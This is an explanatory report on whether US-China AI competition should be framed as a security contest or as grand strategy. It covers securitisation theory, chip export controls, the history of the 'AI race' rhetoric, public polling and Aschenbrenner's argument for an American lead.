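# AI competition with China: security contest or grand strategy?

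## What do the security framing and the grand-strategy framing each mean?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since about 2018 officials, company executives and scholars have described the relationship between the two countries as a contest. They frame it in two main ways. In the security framing, the rivalry is mainly a national-security contest over AI capability, meaning what each country's most advanced models can do. In the grand-strategy framing, AI is one part of a long-term national plan that also covers prosperity, domestic society and alliances.

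The question of whether American companies may sell advanced AI chips to Chinese customers brings out the difference. Training a large AI model, and then running it for its users, takes an enormous amount of processing power, which people in the field call compute. Most of it comes from specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of calculations at once, and only a few companies can make them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Governments try to steer who gets such chips through export controls, which are legal limits on selling particular goods to particular countries or buyers. In 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for certain advanced chips bound for China, over concerns, as DW reported, that the Chinese military could use them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the American chip designer,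 could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers. (Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping them, as ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported.)

An official who holds the security framing judges a sale of Nvidia chips to China by how much it would improve Chinese models, how soon, and whether the army would get the chips. If those answers are worrying, Nvidia's lost revenue hardly counts. An official who holds the grand-strategy framing shares these concerns but also considers whether a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, the Chinese company that makes competing chips. Trump administration officials believed it would help Huawei, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. This official also asks whether the sale would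 leave American buyers short and so slow diffusion, the spread of AI through firms, public services and the armed forces. Other considerations are whether Chinese developers would win users in third countries by using the chips to train open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run them, and what Beijing would offer in return for the sale.

The American government's own reasons came from both lists. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump said the policy would support jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, then put the decision into law in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Some of the rule's conditions concern the Chinese buyer, who must screen remote users of the chips. Others concern Americans: exporters must certify that no customer in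 the United States will wait longer for an order, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American users have received. The agency justified the rule as a national-security measure, and even claimed exemption from a presidential order on regulation because the rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". In the agency's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the official in charge spoke instead of strengthening the "American technology ecosystem". Because the agency used national security to justify loosening a security control, the word "security" alone doesn't show which framing is at work. Political scientists have a theory that helps to identify it.

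### How an issue becomes a security matter

Towards the end of the Cold War, security scholars disagreed about whether their subject should cover only military force or also poverty, migration and the environment. Barry Buzan, who worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, proposed a scheme with five sectors (military, political, societal, economic and environmental). His colleague Ole Wæver saw merit in it but warned that if scholars kept adding things to be secured, security would end up covering all of politics. Nobody had explained how an issue came to count as a security problem. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave their answer in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, call the canonical text of what became known as the Copenhagen School.

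Their answer borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married. Wæver argued that the word "security" works in a similar way. A leader who calls an issue a matter of security claims the right to use whatever means the state needs to deal with it.

Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. It begins when a securitising actor, usually somebody with authority, such as a minister, a government department or an influential lobby, makes a securitising move. This is a public claim that something threatens the existence of a referent object, which is often the state but can be an economy, a national identity or an ecosystem. According to the 1998 book,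 an issue is securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Without that acceptance, the claim remains only a securitising move. With it, the actor gains room for extraordinary measures.

E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from a students' textbook, traces the sequence through a real case. After the attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, President Hollande told the French that their country was at war with an army of jihadists, who had attacked it for being a country of liberty. This presented the jihadists as the threat and France as the referent object. He then said that destroying Islamic State was a necessity for the whole international community, which left no room for waiting, and announced border controls and a state of emergency as the way out. France went ahead with the measures and increased its strikes in Syria. The chapter counts this as a successful securitisation.

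The same steps apply fairly easily to AI. Suppose a senator says that American democracy will not survive if China builds the most powerful AI first, that the outcome will be decided within three years, and that the government must therefore take over the leading laboratories. The senator is the actor, democracy is the referent object, and the three-year deadline is the point of no return. The audience might be voters, a few dozen members of Congress, or the officials who would sign the order. Wæver said that the audience varies with the political system and the issue.

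An issue can be securitised even when the threat is real, as it was with Islamic State, which had killed people. The theory is about how a threat comes to be treated, and the same threat could in principle be handled through ordinary politics, as road deaths are. A warning about China doesn't necessarily securitise AI. A politician who argues for a larger research budget on security grounds, and then takes the proposal through the usual committees, has politicised AI, in the Copenhagen School's terms, without securitising it.

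The Copenhagen School generally prefers to handle issues through ordinary politics. Once people accept that survival is at stake, it becomes hard to argue over means and costs, and the people in charge gain power. The School is therefore interested in desecuritisation, which returns an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political debate. Some critics think this preference is too general. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they hold that the climate crisis, for example, is so dire that governments ought to securitise it to mobilise the resources.

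Scholars also disagree about what the audience does. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* treats a security claim as partly a warning and partly a promise, so its natural addressees are the party accused of making the threat and the people promised protection. A government may go ahead over the objections of both. Everyone else who endorses or contests the claim does so on behalf of others, and the article classes them as "functional actors", a category that the 1998 book had left vague. It also identifies a group who request securitisation but cannot carry it out. For example, arms companies ask governments to treat something as a threat, sometimes to sell their products and sometimes because they see a real danger. AI companies that urge Washington to act against China are in much the same position, though this does not show which of the two motives they have.

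### Practices without speeches, and the question of justice

The original theory fits dramatic speeches best, but most security policy is undramatic. From 2005 onwards, the political scientist Thierry Balzacq revised the theory to address this, arguing that securitisation is an interaction in a particular setting, where the speaker's power, the context and an active audience all affect the result. His 2011 book assumes that the audience is central, that actors and their context depend on each other, and that the *dispositif* (roughly, the standing apparatus of rules, tools and institutions) shapes what happens. Research in this line studies border fences, shared databases and new agencies, which can put an issue on a security footing without anyone declaring an emergency and lead the public to see it as a security issue. Balzacq later argued that the theory is now distinctive because it combines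 the speech act with a study of practices and processes.

Export controls show why Balzacq's revision is useful. The chip rule of January 2026 took effect the day it was published, with no advance notice or public comment period, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the procedure American agencies ordinarily follow. This is an extraordinary measure by the standard of ordinary rule-making, but Congress wrote the exemption into a statute and officials routinely rely on it. Someone who looked only for speeches about survival would miss it, while someone using Balzacq's version would ask who holds the licensing power, what they must prove to use it, and whom they need not consult.

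Neither version provides a way to judge whether a given securitisation is right. Rita Floyd tried to fill that gap in *The Morality of Security* with criteria modelled on the just war tradition, which she summarises in *Symposium introduction*. Five of them govern when securitisation may begin. There must be an objective existential threat, one sufficiently likely to endanger the survival or essential character of its target. The referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, must deserve defence. A political order does if it meets a minimum of its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders. The securitising actor must sincerely intend to protect the referent object. The expected good must exceed the expected harm. Securitisation must also have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics.

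Three more criteria apply while the measures last. The measures should address only the threat that prompted them, do no more harm than is needed to work, and respect certain human rights. Under the last three, which cover how securitisation ends, officials must stop when the threat has gone (or at once, if the securitisation was never just), should say publicly that they have stopped, and should do enough repair to prevent a relapse. Meeting the first five criteria makes securitisation permissible but not required. In Floyd's view, it becomes a duty only when ordinary politics has failed and it is the last resort. *When is securitization morally required* develops this condition.

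Applied to AI, the list gives sceptics and hawks specific conditions to argue about. The first matters most, since Floyd holds that none of the others can be met without it. Here the question is whether Chinese leadership in AI is a probable danger to the survival or essential character of the United States, or a serious loss of advantage. An official who could show only lost advantage would have good grounds for spending, competition and ordinary regulation, but not for emergency powers. The sincerity test is relevant to firms and politicians who stand to gain from calling AI a security threat. The last of the five opening conditions requires comparing what a drastic measure would achieve with what a more ordinary policy would, a step that advocates of drastic measures often skip.

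The test is hard to apply because experts disagree about probability, and Floyd concedes that there may be no real securitisation that passes every test. Ian Loader, a criminologist writing in the same symposium, adds that officials commonly deny that they are securitising anything, sometimes while doing it. They can then reject the test itself as well as its result.

### Grand strategy in a narrow and a broad sense

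The term "grand strategy" comes from another part of the study of international politics, and writers use it in two senses. The narrow sense covers only security. *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines it as "a state's theory for how to best secure itself", almost the same formula the political scientist Barry Posen used in the 1980s. A grand strategy in this sense is a set of claims about cause and effect, for example that an alliance will deter an attack or that an industry will sustain an army, and those claims can be wrong.

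Lonergan and Jensen's own case shows how much the narrow sense can cover. They argue for restraint, the school of American strategy that would rely on geography and nuclear deterrence and cut military commitments abroad. On this view, a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it were large enough to undermine U.S. security, and they write that China's pursuit of AI dominance "is not an existential threat". (If they are right, Floyd's first condition fails and the others don't need checking.) Their remedies are mostly economic: investment in data, compute and energy at home, and partnerships with the countries that make chips or mine critical minerals. Their goal is still security, and they treat prosperity as the base of national power.

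The broad sense of grand strategy is a state's plan for matching all its means, military and other, to its long-term ends, which here also include prosperity and social cohesion, valued for their own sake. Both senses can support the same policy for years before they conflict. For example, a programme to put AI into hospitals and schools might raise living standards but do nothing for the military balance. A strategist in the narrow sense would have reason to fund it only if it increased national power, but in the broad sense it would count as a success. The grand-strategy framing of AI rivalry uses the term broadly, and so does this report from here on. It is unclear whether states can follow such plans at all, and Lonergan and Jensen themselves concede that grand strategy has often been an illusion.

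### Why the two are not opposites

Securitisation and grand strategy describe different things, so a government does not have to choose between them. Securitisation concerns the mode of politics, meaning whether leaders treat the issue as an emergency or debate it and legislate in the usual way. Grand strategy concerns scope, meaning how many ends the government pursues and with which means. A government has to decide on both, and its decision on one does not fix its decision on the other. The table shows the possible combinations. This classification is the report's own, and none of the authors above proposes it.

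| | Normal politics | Exceptional politics |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope: the most capable AI | Commercial race: companies compete to build the best models under ordinary law, perhaps with public research money | State crash programme: the government directs or takes over frontier development, with secrecy and emergency funds |
| Wide scope: AI together with prosperity, society and alliances | Domestic renewal and diffusion: schools, energy, public services and the use of AI across the economy, through budgets and legislation | Economy-wide restrictions on security grounds: limits on trade, investment, data, minerals or foreign students |

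The security framing tends towards a crash programme, because a contest for survival over a single capability seems to justify extraordinary means. Advocates of the grand-strategy framing mostly have domestic renewal in mind. A simple contrast between the framings is misleading for the other two cells. A commercial race is narrow but uses ordinary means, and companies were running one long before any president took an interest. Economy-wide restriction is as broad as any grand strategy, but it is also the outcome Wæver feared when he warned against extending security to everything. A government that widens its view of the rivalry may move towards either domestic renewal or economy-wide restriction, and the term "grand strategy" does not distinguish between them.

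Real policies also fall between the table's cells, which mark tendencies more than strict categories. The H200 rule has fairly wide aims, since it both protects supply for American customers and limits what China gets. Its mode falls between the columns because it uses case-by-case review under a security statute.

### Race, arms race and cold war

Three phrases dominate public discussion of the rivalry, and people often use them interchangeably. "AI race" means that two or more parties, which may be companies, universities or states, are trying to get ahead. It does not by itself imply that the loser is in danger. "AI competition" is looser, since a competition need not have a finish line.

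In a literature review for the University of Manchester, *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, Richard Heeks and Yujia He (2024) mainly distinguish phrases that invoke security, "AI arms race" and "AI cold war", from those that don't, such as "race". They say that both security phrases present the other state as a threat grave enough to call for exceptional measures, and describe relations between states in military terms. A speaker who moves from "race" to "arms race" has therefore begun to securitise the issue, perhaps without noticing. Heeks and He trace "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*, which referred to an essay by Henry Kissinger on the dangers of AI. The phrase stayed rare in scholarship. They counted 12 sources on Google Scholar that used it in 2019 and 24 in 2023.

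Heeks and He treat the two phrases as overlapping, but the material they collect suggests a working distinction. An arms race is about quantities. Each side builds up weapons, or in this case military AI and the compute behind it, in response to the other, and the natural questions are who is ahead and by how much. Its typical danger is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and provoke a response that leaves both less safe. Another danger is overestimating the rival. During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed.

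A cold war is a whole relationship between states, with an ideological divide, rival coalitions and a struggle for influence in poorer countries, and it may include an arms race. In the table, an arms race belongs with the state crash programme and a cold war with economy-wide restriction. Two states can run an arms race largely between themselves, but some of the writers whom Heeks and He review expect a cold war over AI to force third countries to choose a side, at the risk of harming their relations with the other. Heeks and He also report the complaint that the cold war label reduces a world of many powers, including the European Union, to two camps.

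## How did AI rivalry with China come to be treated as a security matter?

American concern about Chinese AI dates from July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer that traces the rhetoric from 2017 into 2026, reports that American defence and technology firms took notice at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS wrote that America faced a technological contest at least as important as the space race. They described the stakes as technological leadership, which is far less than national survival.

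In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI privately told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", the *New Yorker* later reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

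In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, raised competition with China at a Senate hearing about how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told senators that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat", and that America would fall behind them if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. He presented the position of American companies as the thing at risk, and he wanted fewer rules for them. Much of the later rhetoric has had the same purpose. This differs from what securitisation theory leads one to expect, which is that a speaker who raises an alarm wants unusual powers for the state.

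In 2019 Mark Esper, the defense secretary, cited China's ambitions and called on technology companies to work with the armed forces. The security framing already had critics by then. A commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a foreign-policy think tank, called the phrase "arms race" wrong and counterproductive and recommended a mix of competition and cooperation, though it accepted that China was aggressively pursuing AI for military use and surveillance.

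### From a commission to the chip controls

The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave official standing to the claim that AI rivalry with China was a security matter. In 2021 it told the president and Congress that the United States was not prepared, and that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips. In the Copenhagen School's terms, national security itself had become the referent object, the thing said to be under threat. Yet the commission sent its requests through the usual budgets and legislation, which meant it had politicised AI but not yet securitised it, though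 it was preparing the ground to do so.

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, traces the policy to a few officials who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for Eric Schmidt's commission on AI and national security.

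The Biden administration argued publicly that the Chinese military could use the chips, but in private, officials seem to have had a larger worry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the idea spread among them that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had held with Biden's senior team had come back to China. The excitement over ChatGPT can't explain why officials adopted the first chip controls, which came a month before its release, but it may explain why they held on to the policy.

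Meanwhile, some writers outside government made the claim in full. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and called for tighter chip controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that "the free world's very survival is at stake". His essay fits the textbook definition of a securitising move better than anything officials said in public, because he named an existential threat and what it threatened, and called for an extraordinary response, a trillion-dollar programme to build computing infrastructure and energy supply.

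### The "AI war" and the second Trump administration

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models and that had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The advertisement linked to a letter in which he warned that the country might fall behind and set out a five-point plan. Unlike "race", the word "war" suggests that ordinary considerations of cost no longer apply.

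DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released its R1 model the day before. It performed about as well as some leading American models, and the company claimed to have built it far more cheaply. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" on social media, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Heeks and He discuss the episode in the journal version of their review, describing analysts and company heads who insisted in the press and in congressional hearings that America must win. Washington had answered Sputnik by founding NASA and paying for science education, but the requests that followed R1 were very different. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies. Andreessen had already argued against safety regulation,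 saying that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk AI posed.

The government adopted the language of a race in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan addressed federal agencies, the industry and, less directly, foreign buyers of American technology. It called on agencies to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of AI infrastructure, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI, above all for the Defense Department. OpenAI had submitted comments on the plan that mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every policy request to China, including its request for looser copyright rules for training data.

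The definition of winning had changed, though. Several of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was near, and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. This is a commercial aim expressed in the language of security, which explains how the administration could speak of a race for dominance while approving chip sales to China.

The National Security Strategy, which presidents must by law send to Congress, changed in the same direction. In his first, in 2017, Trump called China a strategic competitor, and the Biden administration later called it the most serious long-term challenge to the international order. In the late 2025 version, the Trump administration discussed China largely in terms of trade and economic independence, along with deterring a war over Taiwan, and said that American technology and standards should lead the world in AI, biotechnology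 and quantum computing. Cabinet members still used the older language. In recordings that open *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a podcast from the think tank Brookings, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country cannot lose "the AI arms race", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is trailing substantially.

### Commercial motives and sincere fears

To find out how scholars view the rivalry, Heeks and He searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for "AI cold war", kept the 62 relevant publications that had appeared by 2024, and added policy papers from government bodies, congressional commissions and think tanks. They conclude that securitisation largely drives the "AI cold war" narrative, with officials and commentators seeing AI as essential to national security and to a contest of ideologies. Writers who accept the narrative argue that AI has both civilian and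 military uses, that it spreads through ordinary products and is harder to contain within borders than a missile, and that governments and defence contractors are already spending heavily on it.

The critics in their sample make three main complaints. The first is that Americans exaggerate what China can do. One 2024 work, for example, counted 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China, though this was before DeepSeek's R1. The second is that large technology companies promote the narrative to avoid regulation and attract public money. According to some of the same literature, in China the central government, rather than companies, frames AI as a security matter. The third is that the narrative causes harm, including militarisation and suspicion of Chinese-American scientists. Because the authors searched for the phrase itself, their sample probably over-represents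 people with strong feelings about it, and it is better evidence of what scholars argue than of what moved officials.

Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir, a data company with many military clients, and Scale AI were pressing it to spend more on AI to counter China. It also reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, and it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, Andreessen's firm funded a website telling residents that the bill would let China take the lead. In 2025 an advocacy group with Meta funding ran advertisements about the race with China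 while opposing state AI laws.

These facts show who gained, but not that lobbying caused the spending, which might have grown anyway as the technology improved. The article's author grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and some of the works in Heeks and He's review also find real security worries behind the rhetoric. The critics' work also overlaps. The author based the article on a forthcoming paper written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a scholar of AI governance, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the same scholar for the claim that American-linked actors almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar verdict, that the race narrative began as a fiction. Repetition across these publications is not independent confirmation.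 Transformer also discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded two of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking.

The companies' requests are perhaps more telling than the money. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls to keep China behind, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both positions suit the companies, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia would like to supply them. The companies could also be sincere, because people often come to believe what benefits them. Their motives can't settle whether China is dangerous, since a self-serving claim can be true, but they are a reason to want evidence from people with no commercial stake.

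### Whether Washington accepted the claim

Under the Copenhagen School's definition, these speeches could securitise AI rivalry only if an audience accepted the claim. Members of Congress and officials have largely accepted that AI is a contest with China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, describes industry witnesses linking unrestricted AI development to American values, and senators then making the same link. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that when Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without European-style regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

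Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, doubted that this amounted to much. He was writing in early 2025, a week after the publication of an essay by Schmidt, Wang and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who assumed in "Superintelligence Strategy" that the security services would be heavily involved. Leicht uses "securitisation" differently from Wæver. For him, AI becomes more securitised whenever control over it moves from civilian and commercial hands to the national-security agencies, on a scale from the internet at the low end to the Manhattan Project at the top.

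Leicht found little movement on that scale. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget, and he saw no sign that the department was recruiting leading researchers or amassing chips. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing capacity for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian matters, though he could easily have called it a military victory. Leicht gave reasons to expect this situation to last. Private investors were already paying for AI development, rivalry among American laboratories kept them moving, and the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted the government to stay out. Leicht accepted that an external shock could overturn this.

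Why, then, did so many people treat securitisation as certain? Leicht's answer is that the prediction helps several groups. Established AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out newcomers. Defence start-ups would gain contracts. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who refused to regulate a commercial product might regulate a strategic one. Others then adjusted in anticipation, rewriting their proposals in the language of security so as to fit the policy they expected, and in this way moved money and attention towards it. He mocks the result with "Quick, rename the safety institute!" (Britain had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and America's soon lost the word "safety" too.)

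Events since then have supported part of his argument. Private companies still own and run the leading American laboratories. In October 2026 the heads of some of those companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But the armed forces have moved closer to the most advanced models. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey study, mentions public disputes between governments and technology companies over the terms on which the military may use them.

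Leicht assumed that securitisation meant state intervention, and did not foresee how well security language would work as an argument for leaving companies alone. In 2025 and 2026 the White House used the Chinese threat mostly to justify fewer rules and faster construction, so control stayed in private hands even as the rhetoric became more alarming. Chip exports are the exception, because the government kept its licensing power while relaxing the rules.

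Leicht's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy is plausible but hard to test, because more capable AI would have attracted the security agencies whatever anyone predicted. He allows that he may have underrated AI's importance to them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises a version that crosses borders, in which China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

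### What the public thinks

Voters appear to agree that the contest matters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 people that spring. Asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, 72 per cent chose 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 per cent chose 10. Seventy-two per cent also reported a similar level of concern about China leading. RAND took these results as a "resounding yes" to the administration's view.

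Respondents give up nothing by answering such a question, however, and their detailed answers are less warlike. People who knew AI better cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, so RAND concludes that the worry comes from attitudes to China in general. That fits a finding by American Compass, a conservative think tank, that most Americans regard Chinese firms as intertwined with the Chinese military, a view more common on the right and among older people. Yet DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both main app stores within days of the Sputnik comparison.

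Many people doubt that America will stay ahead in AI. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) describes a Gallup survey in which only 15 per cent of Americans were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and clear majorities in 11 of them thought China was already ahead in AI capability. If believing that China leads were enough to make people treat AI as an emergency, the polls should also show that they want it developed faster.

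In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times, Americans put controlling AI ahead of competing with China. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. In the same poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 per cent of Republicans considered it important for America to be the leader in AI, against 34 per cent of Democrats.

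Polls that made voters choose between caution on AI and staying ahead of China also found that most chose caution. In December 2025, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording favours caution, since few people will say they oppose a careful approach. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a harder test. In April, Swartz's firm, Change Research, surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead, although most voters in another of its surveys a year earlier had supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down.

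It matters who pays for such polls. A creative-industry campaign that wants limits on AI commissioned the survey reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). Sponsor bias is a weaker objection to Gallup's poll, because its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Transformer lists with Schmidt among the influences on Biden's China policy. Still, 80 per cent of adults in that poll wanted to keep safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. An undated summary from America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group that warns against limits on AI, claims that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, but it also shows that only a minority wanted rapid development.

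### Experiments with the message

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe used an early national survey to test whether hearing AI described as an arms race changes people's opinions. They published it in 2019 through the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford. The polling company YouGov supplied the 2,000 participants, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, which housed the centre. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One randomly chosen group read nothing more, while the other participants each read one of three versions of a short news article. In the nationalist version, a senior National Security Council official said America should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second version quoted Elon Musk warning that the race could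 cause a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning, along with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how far they agreed that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the arms race. They also said how far they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they agreed weakly with both statements, and the two answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of -0.05). The nationalist article had little effect. Only the Musk version had a clear one, lowering agreement with military investment by an estimated 27 per cent. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain that the two policies conflict.

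Even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only the effect of a further argument. It could not show how the phrase "arms race" affects people who haven't heard it, which limits its value as evidence about securitisation. The opinions also date from before ChatGPT.

Later tests of the message are cruder. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal test, asked 42 members of a Telegram channel to estimate the chances of cooperation, about half of them after imagining a Chinese breakthrough, but the group was too small to settle anything. The Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* paired nine arguments for building data centres against one another. The promise of jobs won 65 per cent of its pairings and economic growth 60 per cent, while the AI arms race won 40 per cent and a warning about Chinese data storage 39 per cent. In another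 Rainey Center test, arguments about taxes and jobs again did better than the one about China, though the researchers thought the China argument still mattered and advised campaigners to combine them.

*Beyond Killer Robots* is more encouraging for advocates of the security framing. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as beneficial were substantially more supportive of these uses, but so were people who saw it as risky, which the researchers had not predicted.

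Still, the arms-race argument seems to do better with officials than with voters. The government could issue its January 2026 chip rule without inviting public comment, but a data centre needs land, water, electricity and the tolerance of the people nearby. In a June 2026 survey of American voters reported in Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026), 54 per cent said more data centres were not worth the strain on local resources, while 29 per cent said they were important for national security and competing with China.

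## What is the case for treating the rivalry as a security contest?

The argument for the security framing rests on four premises. Advanced AI has direct uses in war, cyberattacks and intelligence work. A lead in AI can grow by itself, because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A large enough lead would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. China would use such an advantage against other countries. Proponents conclude that it is worth making large sacrifices to deny China chips, develop AI quickly and keep the results secret.

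In this form, the conclusion depends on all four premises. If each is 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true is only about 24 per cent. That may be enough to justify precautions, since people insure their houses against far less likely fires, but it means that the drawbacks of those precautions matter.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a large lead

The best-known version of this case is in Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. They would also automate the factories, so the leading country's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year.

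He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead does in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and was dug in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and stealth, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage.

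Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He adds that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could be enough.

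He did not think America's lead was safe. He thought China could build power stations and data centres faster than America, and could steal the key algorithms from laboratories that guarded them badly. He therefore wanted the laboratories locked down within one or two years, the big computing clusters built in America, and the companies working with the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Aschenbrenner also wants a long American lead for the sake of safety. Nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people. A country two months ahead of its rival would be afraid to slow down, but a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety work and still be first. Once America was certain to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. He considers a treaty before that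 point fanciful, because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

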